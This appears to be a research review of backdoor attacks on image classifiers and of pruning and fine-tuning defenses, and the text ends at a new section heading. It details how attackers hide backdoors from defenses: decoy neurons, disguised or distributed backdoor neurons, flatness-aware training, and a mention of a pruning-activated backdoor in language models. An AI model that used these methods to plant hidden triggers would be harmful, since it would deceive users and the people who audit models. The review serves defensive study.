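# Backdoor attacks that resist pruning by spreading the trigger across many neurons

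## Backdoors and the defenses that look for them in single neurons

A backdoor is hidden behavior that a neural network shows only when its input contains a trigger, a pattern or transformation that an attacker has chosen. Otherwise the network works as its user expects. Most research on backdoors concerns image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed set of classes. The backdoor nearly always makes the classifier put any picture that contains the trigger into one class chosen by the attacker, called the target class. Many defenses assume that a few units inside the network produce this behavior, so that a defender can find those units and switch them off. Since 2018, researchers taking the attacker's role have designed backdoors that violate this assumption.

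In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) rebuilt Chen and colleagues' attack on face recognition, which uses a pair of sunglasses as the trigger. They started with 100 photographs of each of 1,283 people. They picked 180 of these people at random, superimposed the same sunglasses on their faces, and changed the labels to a single target person. The network trained on the mixture identified ordinary faces with 97.8% accuracy, but it identified every test face with the sunglasses as the target. For example, it labeled a photograph of the actor Mark Wahlberg wearing them as the actor A. J. Cook.

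The two standard measures are clean accuracy, the share of untriggered test inputs that the network classifies correctly, and attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that it assigns to the target class. Researchers usually exclude images that already belong to the target class from the second measure. An attacker needs both to be high. Users normally test a new model on held-out data and reject it if it performs badly, so high clean accuracy keeps the backdoor from being noticed. Planting a backdoor need not reduce clean accuracy much. In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues planted backdoors in four classifiers by adding training images with a small white square in the corner, covering about 1% of the picture. Attack success exceeded 97% in all four, and the largest loss of clean accuracy was 2.62 percentage points.

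Attackers differ in what they control. A data-poisoning attacker can only slip altered examples into the training data, and the share of altered examples is called the poisoning rate. The victim then trains the network as usual, and the training algorithm determines where in the network the backdoor forms. An attacker who wants to choose which neurons carry the backdoor generally needs the control of a supply-chain attacker, who trains the model or edits its weights afterwards and then hands it over. This can happen whenever someone rents training from an outside service or downloads a pretrained network. Liu and colleagues assume a supply-chain attacker who can add any number of poisoned examples, change the learning rate or set weights by hand, but cannot see the user's test data or alter the architecture. Li, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*,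 tested their defense on twelve attacks and found that those using control over training or weights were generally harder to remove than those that only poison data.

### Why poisoned training leaves backdoor neurons

A neuron is one unit of a layer. In a convolutional layer, the usual building block of image classifiers, a neuron is one output channel, which is the map of responses that a single filter produces as it passes over the image. Most image classifiers apply a function called ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, so a neuron is either dormant, with an output of zero, or active to some degree.

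A network needs spare capacity to learn a backdoor on top of its ordinary task. Gu and colleagues, whose BadNets attack uses a fixed patch as its trigger, found that capacity in neurons that were dormant on clean images but active on triggered ones. Liu and colleagues saw the same pattern in their face and speech recognition networks.

Backdoors may concentrate in a few neurons because of how the training data is poisoned. According to *ABS* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019), the training set usually contains two versions of the same pictures, one clean and correctly labeled, the other with the trigger and the target label. Because the trigger is the only difference between the versions and is the same each time, the training algorithm treats it as a strong and very regular feature of the target class, and one neuron or a small set of neurons comes to represent it. This feature also has to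 override everything else in the picture. An ordinary class occupies a bounded region in the space of possible activations. After poisoning, the target class also occupies a region that runs right across this space, so once the compromised neuron reaches a certain value, the network outputs the target class almost regardless of the other neurons' values.

Li and colleagues describe backdoor training as learning two tasks at once, one on clean examples and one on poisoned ones. To stay hidden, the backdoor must not disturb the clean task, so the two tasks are largely independent and the network can divide its neurons between them. Li and colleagues allow that some neurons may serve both.

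*Neural Cleanse* shows that a small fraction of a layer's neurons can be enough for a backdoor to work. Wang and colleagues ranked the neurons in the second-to-last layer of their infected networks by how much more active they were on triggered images than on clean ones. When they kept the top 1% and set all the others to zero, the backdoor still worked. In the traffic-sign classifier, the average activation of those neurons rose from about 43 on clean images to 304 on images with the trigger.

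Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, turned this kind of comparison into a general measure, the trigger-activated change (TAC). For channel $k$ of layer $l$ it is

$$\mathrm{TAC}_k^{(l)}(\mathcal{D})=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{D}}\left\lVert F_k^{(l)}(x)-F_k^{(l)}(\delta(x))\right\rVert_2$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is a set of test images, $F_k^{(l)}(x)$ is the channel's output for image $x$, and $\delta(x)$ is the same image with the trigger added. One runs every image through the network twice, once clean and once triggered, takes the size of the difference in the channel's output, and averages. In a network infected with BadNets, some layers contained a few channels whose TAC lay far above the rest. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, plotted the TAC of 512 neurons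 under a range of common attacks and found values substantially higher than in clean networks, with prominent peaks.

Only someone who knows the trigger can compute TAC, because $\delta$ appears in the formula. A researcher who planted the backdoor can use TAC to check whether a defense removed the right neurons. A defender has the model and perhaps a few hundred clean images, but no triggered ones, and so can't compute it. Even in research, TAC measures only how strongly a neuron reacts to the trigger, not how far that reaction moves the output toward the target class, so the backdoor may still work without a neuron that has a high TAC.

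What the defender needs is a substitute, some score that is computable without the trigger and ranks the neurons in roughly the same order.

### Pruning the neurons that clean images leave dormant

In 2018, Liu and colleagues used inactivity to choose which neurons to prune. Their defender runs clean images through the network, records each neuron's average activation, and then disables neurons one at a time, starting with the least active. The defender measures clean accuracy after each removal and stops when it falls below a preset limit. Liu and colleagues pruned only the last convolutional layer, because later layers encode features more sparsely and a removal there has more effect. This pruning requires running the network but not training it.

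The procedure has three phases. First, the defender removes neurons that neither clean nor triggered images activate, and clean accuracy and attack success stay the same. The defender then removes neurons that only triggered images activate, and attack success falls while clean accuracy holds. Finally, the defender reaches neurons that clean images activate, and stops when clean accuracy starts to drop. Without the trigger, the defender cannot measure attack success and sees only the drop in accuracy, so the method depends on the backdoor neurons coming before the useful ones in the ranking.

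Pruning weakened the backdoors in all three networks that Liu and colleagues attacked. Besides the face classifier, these were a speech recognizer for spoken digits, where a burst of noise makes the network report the next digit up, and a traffic-sign detector, where the trigger is a Post-it note on the sign. Attack success stayed high until the defender had removed between 68% and 82% of the layer's neurons, then dropped sharply. Pruning that lowered clean accuracy by about 4 percentage points reduced attack success from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

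The traffic-sign figure is not comparable with the others. That attack is untargeted, meaning the attacker wants the sign misread as any wrong class. Liu and colleagues therefore defined its success as the relative loss of accuracy, which is one minus the ratio of accuracy on triggered signs to accuracy on clean ones. Ordinary mistakes on triggered signs count toward the attack's success, so a figure near zero is harder to reach.

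The result is encouraging for such a simple method, but it comes from three networks and depends on neurons that are idle most of the time. Wang and colleagues reported that this kind of pruning rapidly damaged the performance of their own traffic-sign classifier. Liu and colleagues then combined pruning with fine-tuning, a short round of further training on clean data, and this combination gave their paper its title.

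### Reconstructing the trigger

If the missing ingredient is the trigger, a defender can try to rebuild it. In Neural Cleanse the defender takes each class in turn, supposes that it is the target, and searches for the smallest patch that would send clean images of every other class into it. The search adjusts two things: a pattern of colors $\Delta$, and a mask $m$ with values between 0 and 1 that sets how far the pattern covers each pixel. An image $x$ becomes

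$$x'=(1-m)\cdot x+m\cdot\Delta$$

and the search minimizes the classification error with respect to the supposed target, plus a penalty on the total size of the mask. It keeps the penalty low enough for the patch to work on more than 99% of the clean images. For an ordinary class the patch has to be large, since it must overcome the real content of the picture. For the target class of a backdoor a small one suffices, because the network already contains a shortcut. A class whose patch is abnormally small compared with the others is the suspected target.

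With this reconstructed trigger, the defender can approximate the TAC calculation. Wang and colleagues rank the neurons of the second-to-last layer by the gap between their mean activation on clean images and on images with the reconstructed trigger. They prune from the largest gap downward until the network no longer responds to the reconstructed trigger. Unlike the 2018 method, this one has a stopping rule that is based on the backdoor itself.

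Pruning 30% of the layer's neurons in the traffic-sign classifier reduced attack success to nearly zero and lowered clean accuracy by 5.06 points. Two other networks required pruning between 10% and 30%. A face classifier with only 160 neurons in that layer lost more accuracy, dropping from 97.55% to 81.4% by the time attack success had fallen to 1.6%. Wang and colleagues then pruned the last convolutional layer instead, where removing at most 8% of the neurons brought attack success below 1% in all four networks and lowered accuracy by less than 0.8 points. The choice of layer evidently matters a lot, and a defender may have to try several.

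These numbers seem to conflict with the earlier finding that 1% of the neurons is enough to activate the backdoor. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to redundancy. After the top 1% are removed, lower-ranked neurons can still carry the trigger's signal to the output. So even with a plain white-square backdoor, a defender must remove many more neurons to stop it than are needed to activate it.

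The method also depends on how well the search reconstructs the trigger. It did poorly on two face classifiers infected with the Trojan attack, in which the attacker picks internal neurons and then designs a trigger to excite them. The search found a patch that worked, but the patch was much smaller than the real trigger and activated somewhat different neurons. In one classifier, pruning 30% of the layer cut the reconstructed trigger's success rate to 10.1%, while the attacker's original trigger still worked 87.3% of the time.

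ABS, short for Artificial Brain Stimulation, picks suspect neurons before it looks for a trigger. The defender supplies the model and as few as one clean image per class. For a given image, ABS varies the activation of one neuron, holds the other neurons in its layer at the values they took on that image, and records each class's output score as a curve. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a neuron has the value 20 on a clean picture, and raising it to 70 lifts the score for "car" from 0.1 to 1.2 and changes the network's prediction. With ReLU, the curves consist of straight segments and can be calculated exactly, but the number of segments can grow exponentially with the number of layers. ABS therefore samples points along each curve and takes more of them where the slope changes.

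The next step is to choose suspects from the curves:

1. For each neuron and each class, ABS measures how far the peak of the curve rises above the original score.
2. It does this for all the available images and keeps the smallest rise, because a backdoor should work on any picture, whereas an ordinary feature often helps only on some.
3. It subtracts the rise of the second-highest class from that of the highest. Ordinary neurons often stand for features that classes share (one clean neuron in the tests raised two classes about equally), while a backdoor neuron tends to favor the target class alone.
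4. The ten neurons with the largest difference go forward.

Some of the ten will be harmless neurons that respond to distinctive features, so ABS tests each by trying to build a trigger for it. It searches for a small patch that raises the suspect neuron's activation while leaving the other neurons in its layer unchanged. This tends to fail for a harmless neuron, because the same parts of a picture feed many neurons, whereas a backdoor neuron can be raised on its own. ABS then applies the patch to clean images not used in the search and measures the share that the model assigns to the suspected class. If that share is an outlier compared with the shares for 100 randomly chosen neurons, ABS classifies the model as backdoored. The same search can also reconstruct simple image filters, like those on Instagram, which change every picture differently and so leave no fixed patch to find.

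Liu and colleagues tested ABS on 177 backdoored and 144 clean models, spanning seven architectures and six datasets, when most defenses had been tested on fewer than ten models. They report detection rates of 95% to 100% for pixel triggers and 90% to 100% for image filters. These rates are the average success rates of the reconstructed triggers, not the share of backdoored models that a scan would flag. ABS separated backdoored models from clean ones well but not perfectly. In the worst cases, a clean model yielded a "trigger" that worked on 80% of images. One such patch looked like antlers and made the model classify images as deer, because most deer in the training images had antlers. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, Neural Cleanse reached 7% to 27% for pixel triggers with one image per class and 60% to 73% with the full training set. The triggers covered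 about 6% of the image, a size at which Neural Cleanse was already known to work less well.

ABS explicitly assumes that raising one neuron's activation is enough to raise the target class's score. This held for every model examined. On average, between two and eight compromised neurons were found per model, and a trigger built from any one of them worked.

### Disturbing the network to see which neurons give way

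Other defenses ignore the trigger and look for signs that the network is fragile. In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, Wu and Wang (2021) add adversarial noise to each neuron by multiplying its weights by $1+\delta$ and its bias, the constant term in its input, by $1+\xi$. An optimizer chooses $\delta$ and $\xi$ within a small range $\pm\epsilon$ to maximize the network's error on clean images. This noise causes mistakes in any network, but backdoored networks break down sooner, and most of their mistakes assign images to the target class even though no trigger is present.

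The reason is that backdoor neurons are dormant on clean images, where their output is close to zero. Enlarging the input terms that raise such a neuron's output, and shrinking those that lower it, can be enough to make it fire, and it then does what the attacker trained it to do. The defense therefore scores each neuron by its sensitivity to the noise.

To turn the score into a decision, Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) gives every neuron a mask $m$ between 0 and 1, starting at 1, and solves

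$$\min_{m}\left[\alpha\,\mathcal{L}(m\odot w,\,b)+(1-\alpha)\max_{\delta,\,\xi}\mathcal{L}\big((m+\delta)\odot w,\,(1+\xi)\odot b\big)\right]$$

Here $w$ and $b$ are the network's weights and biases, $\odot$ multiplies each neuron's parameters by that neuron's own factor, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the error on clean images. The first term keeps the masked network accurate. The second keeps it stable under the worst permitted noise, and the easiest way to do this is to lower the masks of the neurons through which the noise raises the error. ANP then prunes every neuron whose mask has dropped below a threshold, 0.2 in the experiments. ResNet-18, a common mid-sized image network, has 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons, so there are few masks to fit and 500 clean images are enough.

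Against six attacks on CIFAR-10, ANP cut attack success to below 1% in five cases and to 3.98% in the other, with an average loss of 1.47 points of clean accuracy. The noise was essential, because no mask came near zero when Wu and Wang fitted the masks without it. Too much noise also did harm. With a large $\epsilon$ and ten optimization steps instead of one, one attack still succeeded 31.34% of the time, because so many neurons had become sensitive that the backdoor neurons no longer stood out. The most striking example of a concentrated backdoor is in a four-layer network for handwritten digits, where removing two neurons from the second layer cut attack success to 0.43% and left accuracy at 99.04%. Removing 150 neurons from the same network's fully connected layer instead left attack success higher and accuracy lower.

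Reconstructive Neuron Pruning (RNP), the method of Li and colleagues, damages the network more thoroughly. The defender first adjusts all the weights to increase the error on about 500 clean images, until the network does no better than guessing. Because the images are clean, this mostly destroys the network's ability to classify clean images and leaves the backdoor largely intact. The damaged network also tends to classify every input as the target class, so the defender can identify the target.

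The defender then repairs the network on the same images, but keeps the damaged weights fixed and only scales each filter by a mask between 0 and 1. A repair that could change every weight would simply undo the damage, without revealing which filters are tied to the backdoor. Filters that matter for clean pictures keep masks close to 1, while the masks of backdoor filters fall toward 0. The defender prunes the low-mask filters from the original, undamaged network, removing as many as possible while keeping clean accuracy acceptable. Li and colleagues say the masks fall because the repair repurposes dormant backdoor neurons to make up for lost clean features. They support this with pictures of activations more than with a derivation, so the mechanism is less certain than the outcome. In one network infected with BadNets, removing 41 neurons cut attack success from 100% to 0.20%. RNP did better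 than ANP against nine of the twelve attacks on CIFAR-10.

### Reading the weights alone

Channel Lipschitzness based Pruning (CLP), from Zheng and colleagues, uses no images at all. A small trigger produces a large change inside the network, so somewhere a channel must amplify small changes in its input. The mathematical measure of amplification is the Lipschitz constant, the largest possible ratio between the change in a function's output and the change in its input. An exact value for a channel deep inside a network is out of practical reach, but the weights give an upper bound:

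$$\lVert F_k^{(l)}\rVert_{\mathrm{Lip}}\;\le\;\lVert w_k^{(l)}\rVert_{\mathrm{Lip}}\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}\sigma\big(W^{(i)}\big)$$

The right-hand side is the channel Lipschitz bound (UCLC). Its first factor is how much the channel's own weights $w_k^{(l)}$ can amplify a difference. The product covers the earlier layers, where $\sigma(W^{(i)})$ is the most that layer $i$'s weight matrix can stretch a vector. ReLU never amplifies a difference, so it adds no factor to the bound.

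All channels of a layer share the same product, so they can be compared by their own weights alone. CLP computes this amplification for each channel, takes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ over the layer, and prunes every channel above $\mu+u\cdot s$. The multiplier $u$ is the only setting; Zheng and colleagues used 3 on CIFAR-10 and 5 on Tiny ImageNet, a larger image dataset.

The evidence that a high bound indicates a backdoor is empirical, and the formula does not guarantee it. Zheng and colleagues found a strong correlation between UCLC and TAC in the BadNets network, where most channels with extreme TAC also had an abnormally high UCLC. Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, CLP lowered average attack success from 98.72% to 2.81% and clean accuracy by 0.67 points, in under three seconds on an ordinary processor. However, the best value of $u$ varies with the architecture. For VGG-16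 it was about 9, which did not work on the other networks, and a defender with neither data nor the trigger cannot tell whether a given setting has succeeded.

### How well the rankings hold up

Each of these results comes from the people who proposed the method. Xu and colleagues later compared four of the defenses on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10 with a poisoning rate of 5%. The table gives the attack success rate, in percent, for seven attacks whose designs do not address pruning. These attacks hide the trigger, the latent representation (the pattern of activations in a late layer), or nothing. The fine-pruning column includes the retraining step.

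| Attack | No defense | Fine-pruning | ANP | CLP | RNP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (fixed patch) | 100 | 71.71 | 1.06 | 49.02 | 13.82 |
| Blend (second picture mixed in) | 100 | 99.99 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 57.98 |
| WaNet (slight warping) | 99.37 | 4.60 | 0.49 | 2.12 | 3.17 |
| IAD (different trigger per image) | 97.10 | 1.22 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| LC (labels left correct) | 100 | 93.57 | 24.43 | 0.38 | 33.60 |
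| Narcissus (labels left correct) | 99.64 | 96.54 | 49.18 | 97.82 | 94.59 |
| Adap-blend (some triggered images keep their true label) | 99.67 | 95.50 | 67.73 | 99.62 | 1.56 |

For six of the seven attacks, at least one defense brings the attack success rate below 2%, which supports the view that ordinary backdoors leave neurons that a defender can find. But no single defense does so for all six, and the defender does not know which attack is present. Results also vary between laboratories. CLP leaves BadNets with a 49.02% success rate here, whereas Zheng and colleagues measured 6.42% at the same poisoning rate, on the same dataset and architecture. Some successful defenses also reduce clean accuracy substantially. RNP stops Adap-blend only by lowering clean accuracy from 92.74% to 78.63%.

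In Narcissus, the attacker only poisons data and changes no labels, yet attack success stays above 90% after three of the four defenses. A backdoor can therefore be hard to prune even when nobody arranged its neurons for that purpose, so its survival is weak evidence about how it is distributed across neurons.

### Three ways to defeat the search

An attacker can make the backdoor use neurons that clean inputs also need. Average activation then no longer distinguishes those neurons, and pruning them ruins the classifier along with the backdoor. Liu and colleagues describe two mechanisms in their 2018 paper. The output of ReLU has no upper limit, so a trigger can act through how strongly a neuron fires as well as through which neurons fire. A trigger can also work by suppressing neurons that clean images activate. Under this strategy, the backdoor may still be concentrated in a few neurons.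 Someone with the trigger would find them by their high TAC, but would have difficulty removing them without ruining the classifier.

Some overlap between clean and backdoor neurons exists even when the attacker does nothing to create it. Li, Jiang and Yi (2024), in *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, measured how removing each filter from networks infected with six common attacks changed the error on clean images and the failure rate of the backdoor. Some filters contributed to both clean accuracy and the backdoor, so the split into clean and backdoor neurons is an approximation even for BadNets.

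An attacker can instead make each backdoor neuron look ordinary. These defenses all score each neuron and act on extreme scores, so an attacker who knows how the score is computed can keep it within the normal range. CLP is easy to evade this way because it compares channels only with others in the same layer. If training keeps every channel's amplification near the layer's mean, none will exceed the cutoff, even if the backdoor uses only a few channels. Backdoor filters usually have larger weights than clean filters that matter equally to clean accuracy, but Li, Jiang and Yi suggest that some attacks, such as DFST and LIRA, may produce backdoor filters with small weights, which are hard to tell from useless filters. However, a disguise hides only the properties the attacker thought of. Small weights, for example, do not by themselves protect a neuron from a defender who stimulates it directly.

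Finally, the attacker can spread the backdoor over many neurons, so that each contributes only a little. ABS relies on finding a single neuron that lifts the target class when its activation is raised, and here no such neuron exists. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this problem in the ABS paper and note that the scan could stimulate groups of neurons instead, though it would have vastly more combinations to try. Pruning is also less effective, because a defender has to remove a large part of the network before the trigger fails. The ordinary backdoors in the ABS tests also involved several compromised neurons, but these were redundant, and any one of them was enough to reveal the backdoor. If a backdoor is truly spread out, even a small group of neurons would not be enough to reveal it.

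Papers often fail to distinguish between these strategies because they all produce the same result, a high attack success rate after pruning. For instance, Xu and colleagues describe the weights of their attack, Grond, as hardly distinguishable from those of a clean model, and its backdoor as spread throughout the network. These claims need separate evidence. Activations on clean and triggered images show whether the two share neurons, and the scores defenders use show whether a backdoor neuron looks ordinary. Establishing that a backdoor is spread out requires removing or stimulating neurons in increasingly large groups and counting how many it takes to disable or activate the backdoor.

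## The pruning-aware attack of 2018

After weakening three backdoors by pruning dormant neurons, Liu and colleagues took the attacker's side and asked whether a network can process clean and triggered inputs with the same neurons. Their pruning-aware attack does this. It leaves the defender plenty of dormant neurons to prune, but the backdoor is not in them. Only a supply-chain attacker can carry it out, because it involves taking the network apart and rebuilding it:

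1. The attacker trains the network on clean data.
2. The attacker prunes neurons that are dormant on clean inputs, and chooses how many to remove.
3. The attacker retrains the smaller network on poisoned data. If clean accuracy or attack success is too low, the network lacks the capacity for both tasks, so the attacker puts one neuron back and trains again until both are high enough.
4. The attacker restores all the pruned neurons with their original weights, but lowers their biases.

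The last step is necessary because the user specified the architecture and expects a network of that size. The restored neurons must also stay dormant on clean inputs. Retraining may have changed the input $x$ to such a neuron, but a lower bias $b$ keeps $w\cdot x+b$ below zero, where $w$ is the neuron's weight vector.

The restored neurons act as decoys. A defender who prunes the neurons least active on clean inputs will remove the decoys first, but the backdoor doesn't depend on them. Liu and colleagues argue that the decoys don't reveal the attack, because they have the weights that training without a backdoor would have produced and would be dormant in a clean network too. *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (2025) describes a later attack on language models that instead uses the parameters pruning will remove to cancel out harmful behavior, which then appears only after the user prunes the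 model.

### Clean and backdoor activity on the same few neurons

The pruning-aware attack confines clean and backdoor activity to the same small set of neurons rather than spreading the backdoor across many. In the face network, about 84% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer stay dormant on both clean and triggered images, a larger share than after the ordinary attack. In the traffic-sign network, 3% of the neurons in that layer are active, and in the speech network, 15% are (about 38 of 256). These figures count active neurons and do not measure how much each one contributes to the backdoor, so the backdoor may depend on even fewer.

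Before any defense, the pruning-aware attack performs almost as well as the ordinary attack on two of the three networks. Clean accuracy is 97.4% for faces, compared with 97.8% after the ordinary attack, and 98.8% for speech, compared with 99.0%. Attack success is almost unchanged on both. For traffic signs, Liu and colleagues report a drop in clean accuracy from 84.9% to 82.0%, although they describe it as the same, and attack success falls from 99.1% to 89.9%. This network has the smallest share of active neurons, which may explain the larger drops.

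Pruning alone does not work against this attack. Once the decoy neurons are gone, the defender starts removing neurons that both normal classification and the backdoor rely on. In face recognition, clean accuracy falls first and is below 23% by the time attack success drops. In speech recognition, the two decline together. Pruning reduced the ordinary speech backdoor to 13% attack success while lowering clean accuracy by about 4 points, but the same reduction against this attack lowers clean accuracy by 55 points. In traffic sign recognition, clean accuracy falls while attack success stays high.

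### Why fine-tuning can reach shared neurons

Liu and colleagues next considered a defender who can also fine-tune the network, using a small learning rate so that each update changes the weights only slightly. Fine-tuning AlexNet, the architecture of the speech network, took less than an hour, while training it from scratch can take more than six days.

Fine-tuning can change a neuron only if clean data activates it. Training updates each weight according to the gradient of the error $\mathcal{L}$, which measures how the error would respond to a small change in that weight. For a ReLU neuron with output $a$, the gradient on one input is

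$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w}=\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a}\cdot \mathbf{1}[\,w\cdot x+b>0\,]\cdot x$$

where the term $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is dormant. If a neuron is dormant on every clean input, its gradient is always zero and fine-tuning leaves its weights exactly as the attacker set them. The weights that carry its output to the next layer do not change either, because their gradients are proportional to $a$, which is also zero. A backdoor on dormant neurons can therefore survive fine-tuning. In the pruning-aware attack, clean inputs activate the neurons that carry the backdoor, so fine-tuning does update them.

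Fine-pruning first prunes the network and then fine-tunes it. Pruning removes the backdoor neurons of an ordinary attack, and fine-tuning recovers the lost accuracy. If the attack is pruning-aware, the pruned neurons are decoys, and fine-tuning updates the shared neurons. The table gives clean accuracy followed by attack success, both in percent.

| Network | Attack | No defense | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning |
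|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Ordinary | 97.8 / 100 | 97.8 / 0 | 97.8 / 0 |
| Faces | Pruning-aware | 97.4 / 99.8 | 97.8 / 0 | 97.7 / 0 |
| Speech | Ordinary | 99.0 / 77.0 | 99.0 / 43.5 | 98.8 / 2.0 |
| Speech | Pruning-aware | 98.8 / 78.0 | 98.8 / 52.0 | 98.6 / 0 |
| Traffic signs | Ordinary | 84.9 / 99.1 | 85.7 / 92.1 | 87.3 / 28.8 |
| Traffic signs | Pruning-aware | 82.0 / 89.9 | 87.2 / 41.9 | 87.4 / 36.6 |

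Fine-pruning nearly eliminates both the ordinary and the pruning-aware backdoors in face and speech recognition, and never lowers clean accuracy by more than 0.2 points. For traffic signs, attack success is again measured as a relative loss of accuracy. In absolute terms, the fine-pruned networks correctly classify about 62% of triggered signs after the ordinary attack and 55% after the pruning-aware one, compared with 87% of clean signs.

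These results are stronger evidence that fine-pruning works than they are for the explanation of why it works. If shared neurons expose a backdoor to fine-tuning, then fine-tuning alone should work better against the pruning-aware attack than against the ordinary one. It does on traffic signs, where attack success after fine-tuning is 41.9% for the pruning-aware attack and 92.1% for the ordinary one. On faces, fine-tuning removes both backdoors completely, although the explanation predicts that it should fail against the ordinary one. On speech, it works slightly worse against the pruning-aware attack.

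The speech results also conflict with Liu and colleagues' claim that fine-tuning and fine-pruning work equally well against a pruning-aware attacker. Fine-tuning leaves 52.0% attack success there, and fine-pruning leaves none. Removing decoys that contribute nothing should not make that much difference. The defender probably keeps pruning until clean accuracy starts to fall, and so removes some of the shared neurons too.

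### Choosing an attack and a defense

Since each attack is aimed at a different defense, Liu and colleagues treat the choice as a game. They define the defender's utility as clean accuracy minus attack success, and the attacker's utility as the negative of that. For example, fine-tuning against the ordinary speech attack gives $0.990-0.435=0.555$. The four combinations for speech are:

| Defender's choice | Ordinary attack | Pruning-aware attack |
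|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.555 | 0.468 |
| Fine-pruning | 0.968 | 0.986 |

Fine-pruning is the defender's better choice against either attack. An attacker who expects it does slightly better with the ordinary attack than with the pruning-aware one, but succeeds only 2% of the time.

Liu and colleagues justify the pruning step by arguing that an attacker who expects fine-tuning alone should use the ordinary attack. The speech figures do not support this, because the pruning-aware attack leaves the defender with the lower utility, 0.468. The argument holds for traffic signs, where fine-tuning alone gives the defender a utility of $-0.064$ against the ordinary attack and $0.453$ against the pruning-aware one. Fine-pruning raises these to $0.585$ and $0.508$, so it is again the better defense, but the attacker then does better with the pruning-aware attack.

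The utility weights clean accuracy and attack success equally. A user worried about security would probably give attack success more weight, which would favor fine-pruning even more in these two cases.

### Backdoors that share neurons without being designed to

Ordinary backdoors already share some neurons with the clean task, and later work found cases where this overlap made pruning ineffective or much more damaging to accuracy. In *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses*, Veldanda and Garg (2020) varied ordinary training settings such as the learning rate, the batch size and the initial weights. Some settings produced a sunglasses backdoor whose neurons were also active on clean faces. After fine-pruning, this backdoor still had a 95.97% attack success rate. Across nine attacks on several datasets, fine-pruning brought attack success below 20% only once.

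Veldanda, Liu and colleagues (2020), a group that included all three inventors of fine-pruning, reached a similar conclusion in *NNoculation*. In several of their networks, clean and triggered inputs excited the same neurons, and pruning those neurons reduced clean accuracy so much that retraining could not restore it. For a sunglasses backdoor with the same starting accuracy and attack success as the one above, they report that fine-pruning cut attack success to 30.12% but also cut clean accuracy from 97.89% to 91.40%. The two results probably differ because the defenders pruned by different amounts. If so, fine-pruning can still weaken such a backdoor, but with a much larger loss of clean accuracy than the 0.2 points of 2018. Veldanda and colleagues dropped the pruning step from their own defense and retrained on noisy images with a high learning rate.

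Whether a backdoor uses the same neurons as clean behavior may also depend on the target class. In *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied networks that many participants train jointly without sharing their data. Pruning removed a backdoor that turned the handwritten digit 9 into a 1, but it failed when the target was 5. They attribute the failure to clean and backdoor behavior using the same neurons.

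More recently, *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) reported the same problem in spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in discrete pulses. The attacker poisons data without changing any labels, and pruning that lowers clean accuracy by at most 4 points does not reliably weaken the backdoor. The proposed explanation is again that the trigger relies on neurons the network also uses for clean inputs. The experiment did not test fine-tuning, but the paper predicts that it would restore clean accuracy without removing the backdoor. The 2018 argument implies that fine-tuning would remove it, since clean data would activate those neurons.

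Evidence from ordinary image classifiers supports the more pessimistic prediction, at least when the attacker poisons little data. In *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned backdoored networks on CIFAR-10 at different poisoning rates. Fine-tuning was effective against BadNets and two other attacks at rates of 10% or more, but at 1% it left BadNets with a 99.83% attack success rate. Min and colleagues also plotted the latent representations for another attack, Blend. Triggered images formed a separate cluster at a poisoning rate of 10% but were mixed in with clean images of the target class at 1%.

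The result exposes a gap in the 2018 argument, although overlapping latent representations are not quite the same as shared neurons. A nonzero gradient means that fine-tuning will change a neuron, but the change may not weaken the backdoor. Clean images contain no trigger, so the error on them does not penalize the network's response to it. If the network already classifies clean images well, that error is also too small to drive much change. Min and colleagues removed the BadNets backdoor by forcing a larger change. They replaced the final layer with random weights, froze it, and retrained the rest of the network on clean data. Attack success fell to 3.18%, while clean accuracy dropped from 94.52% to 91.56%.

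### A nearby minimum that keeps the backdoor

Liu and colleagues had anticipated that fine-tuning might leave a backdoor in place, and they could not rule it out. Fine-tuning continues training from weights that the attacker chose. It tends to settle in a nearby local minimum, a set of weights where no small change reduces the error on clean data. If the attacker can find starting weights near a minimum that still contains the backdoor, fine-tuning may end up there. Liu and colleagues suggested adding random noise to the weights before fine-tuning. Enough noise would remove the backdoor, since fine-tuning would then amount to training from scratch, but they left open how much noise that would take.

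Pham, Ta and colleagues (2024), in *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors*, built an attack on this principle. The attacker first trains on a mixture of clean and poisoned data, using an optimizer that favors flat regions, where small changes to the weights barely affect the error. The attacker then imitates the defender by training on clean data alone, with a small learning rate and usually a penalty for forgetting what the network learned earlier. This moves the weights to a point where further clean training has little effect on the backdoor.

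On a German traffic-sign dataset, fine-tuning with a learning rate of 0.01 reduced the attack success of an ordinary BadNets backdoor to 3.09%, but a rate of 0.005 left it at 93.31%. At the higher rate, the version trained by Pham and colleagues stayed at 100%, with clean accuracy at about 98%. On ten classes from ImageNet, which has larger photographs, fine-tuning at the higher rate reduced the resistant backdoor's attack success only to 76.54%.

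Pham and colleagues tested defenses based on retraining and did not prune the network first, so their results confirm the caveat only for the fine-tuning half of fine-pruning. The flat region does appear to matter, because when they used a standard optimizer in the first stage on CIFAR-10 and kept the rest of the procedure, attack success after fine-tuning dropped from 100% to 40.52%. Flatness should also make the backdoor less sensitive to small amounts of random noise, so a defender who follows the 2018 suggestion would probably need to add more noise and then retrain more to recover clean accuracy.

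## Adversarial embedding: making triggered and clean activations look alike

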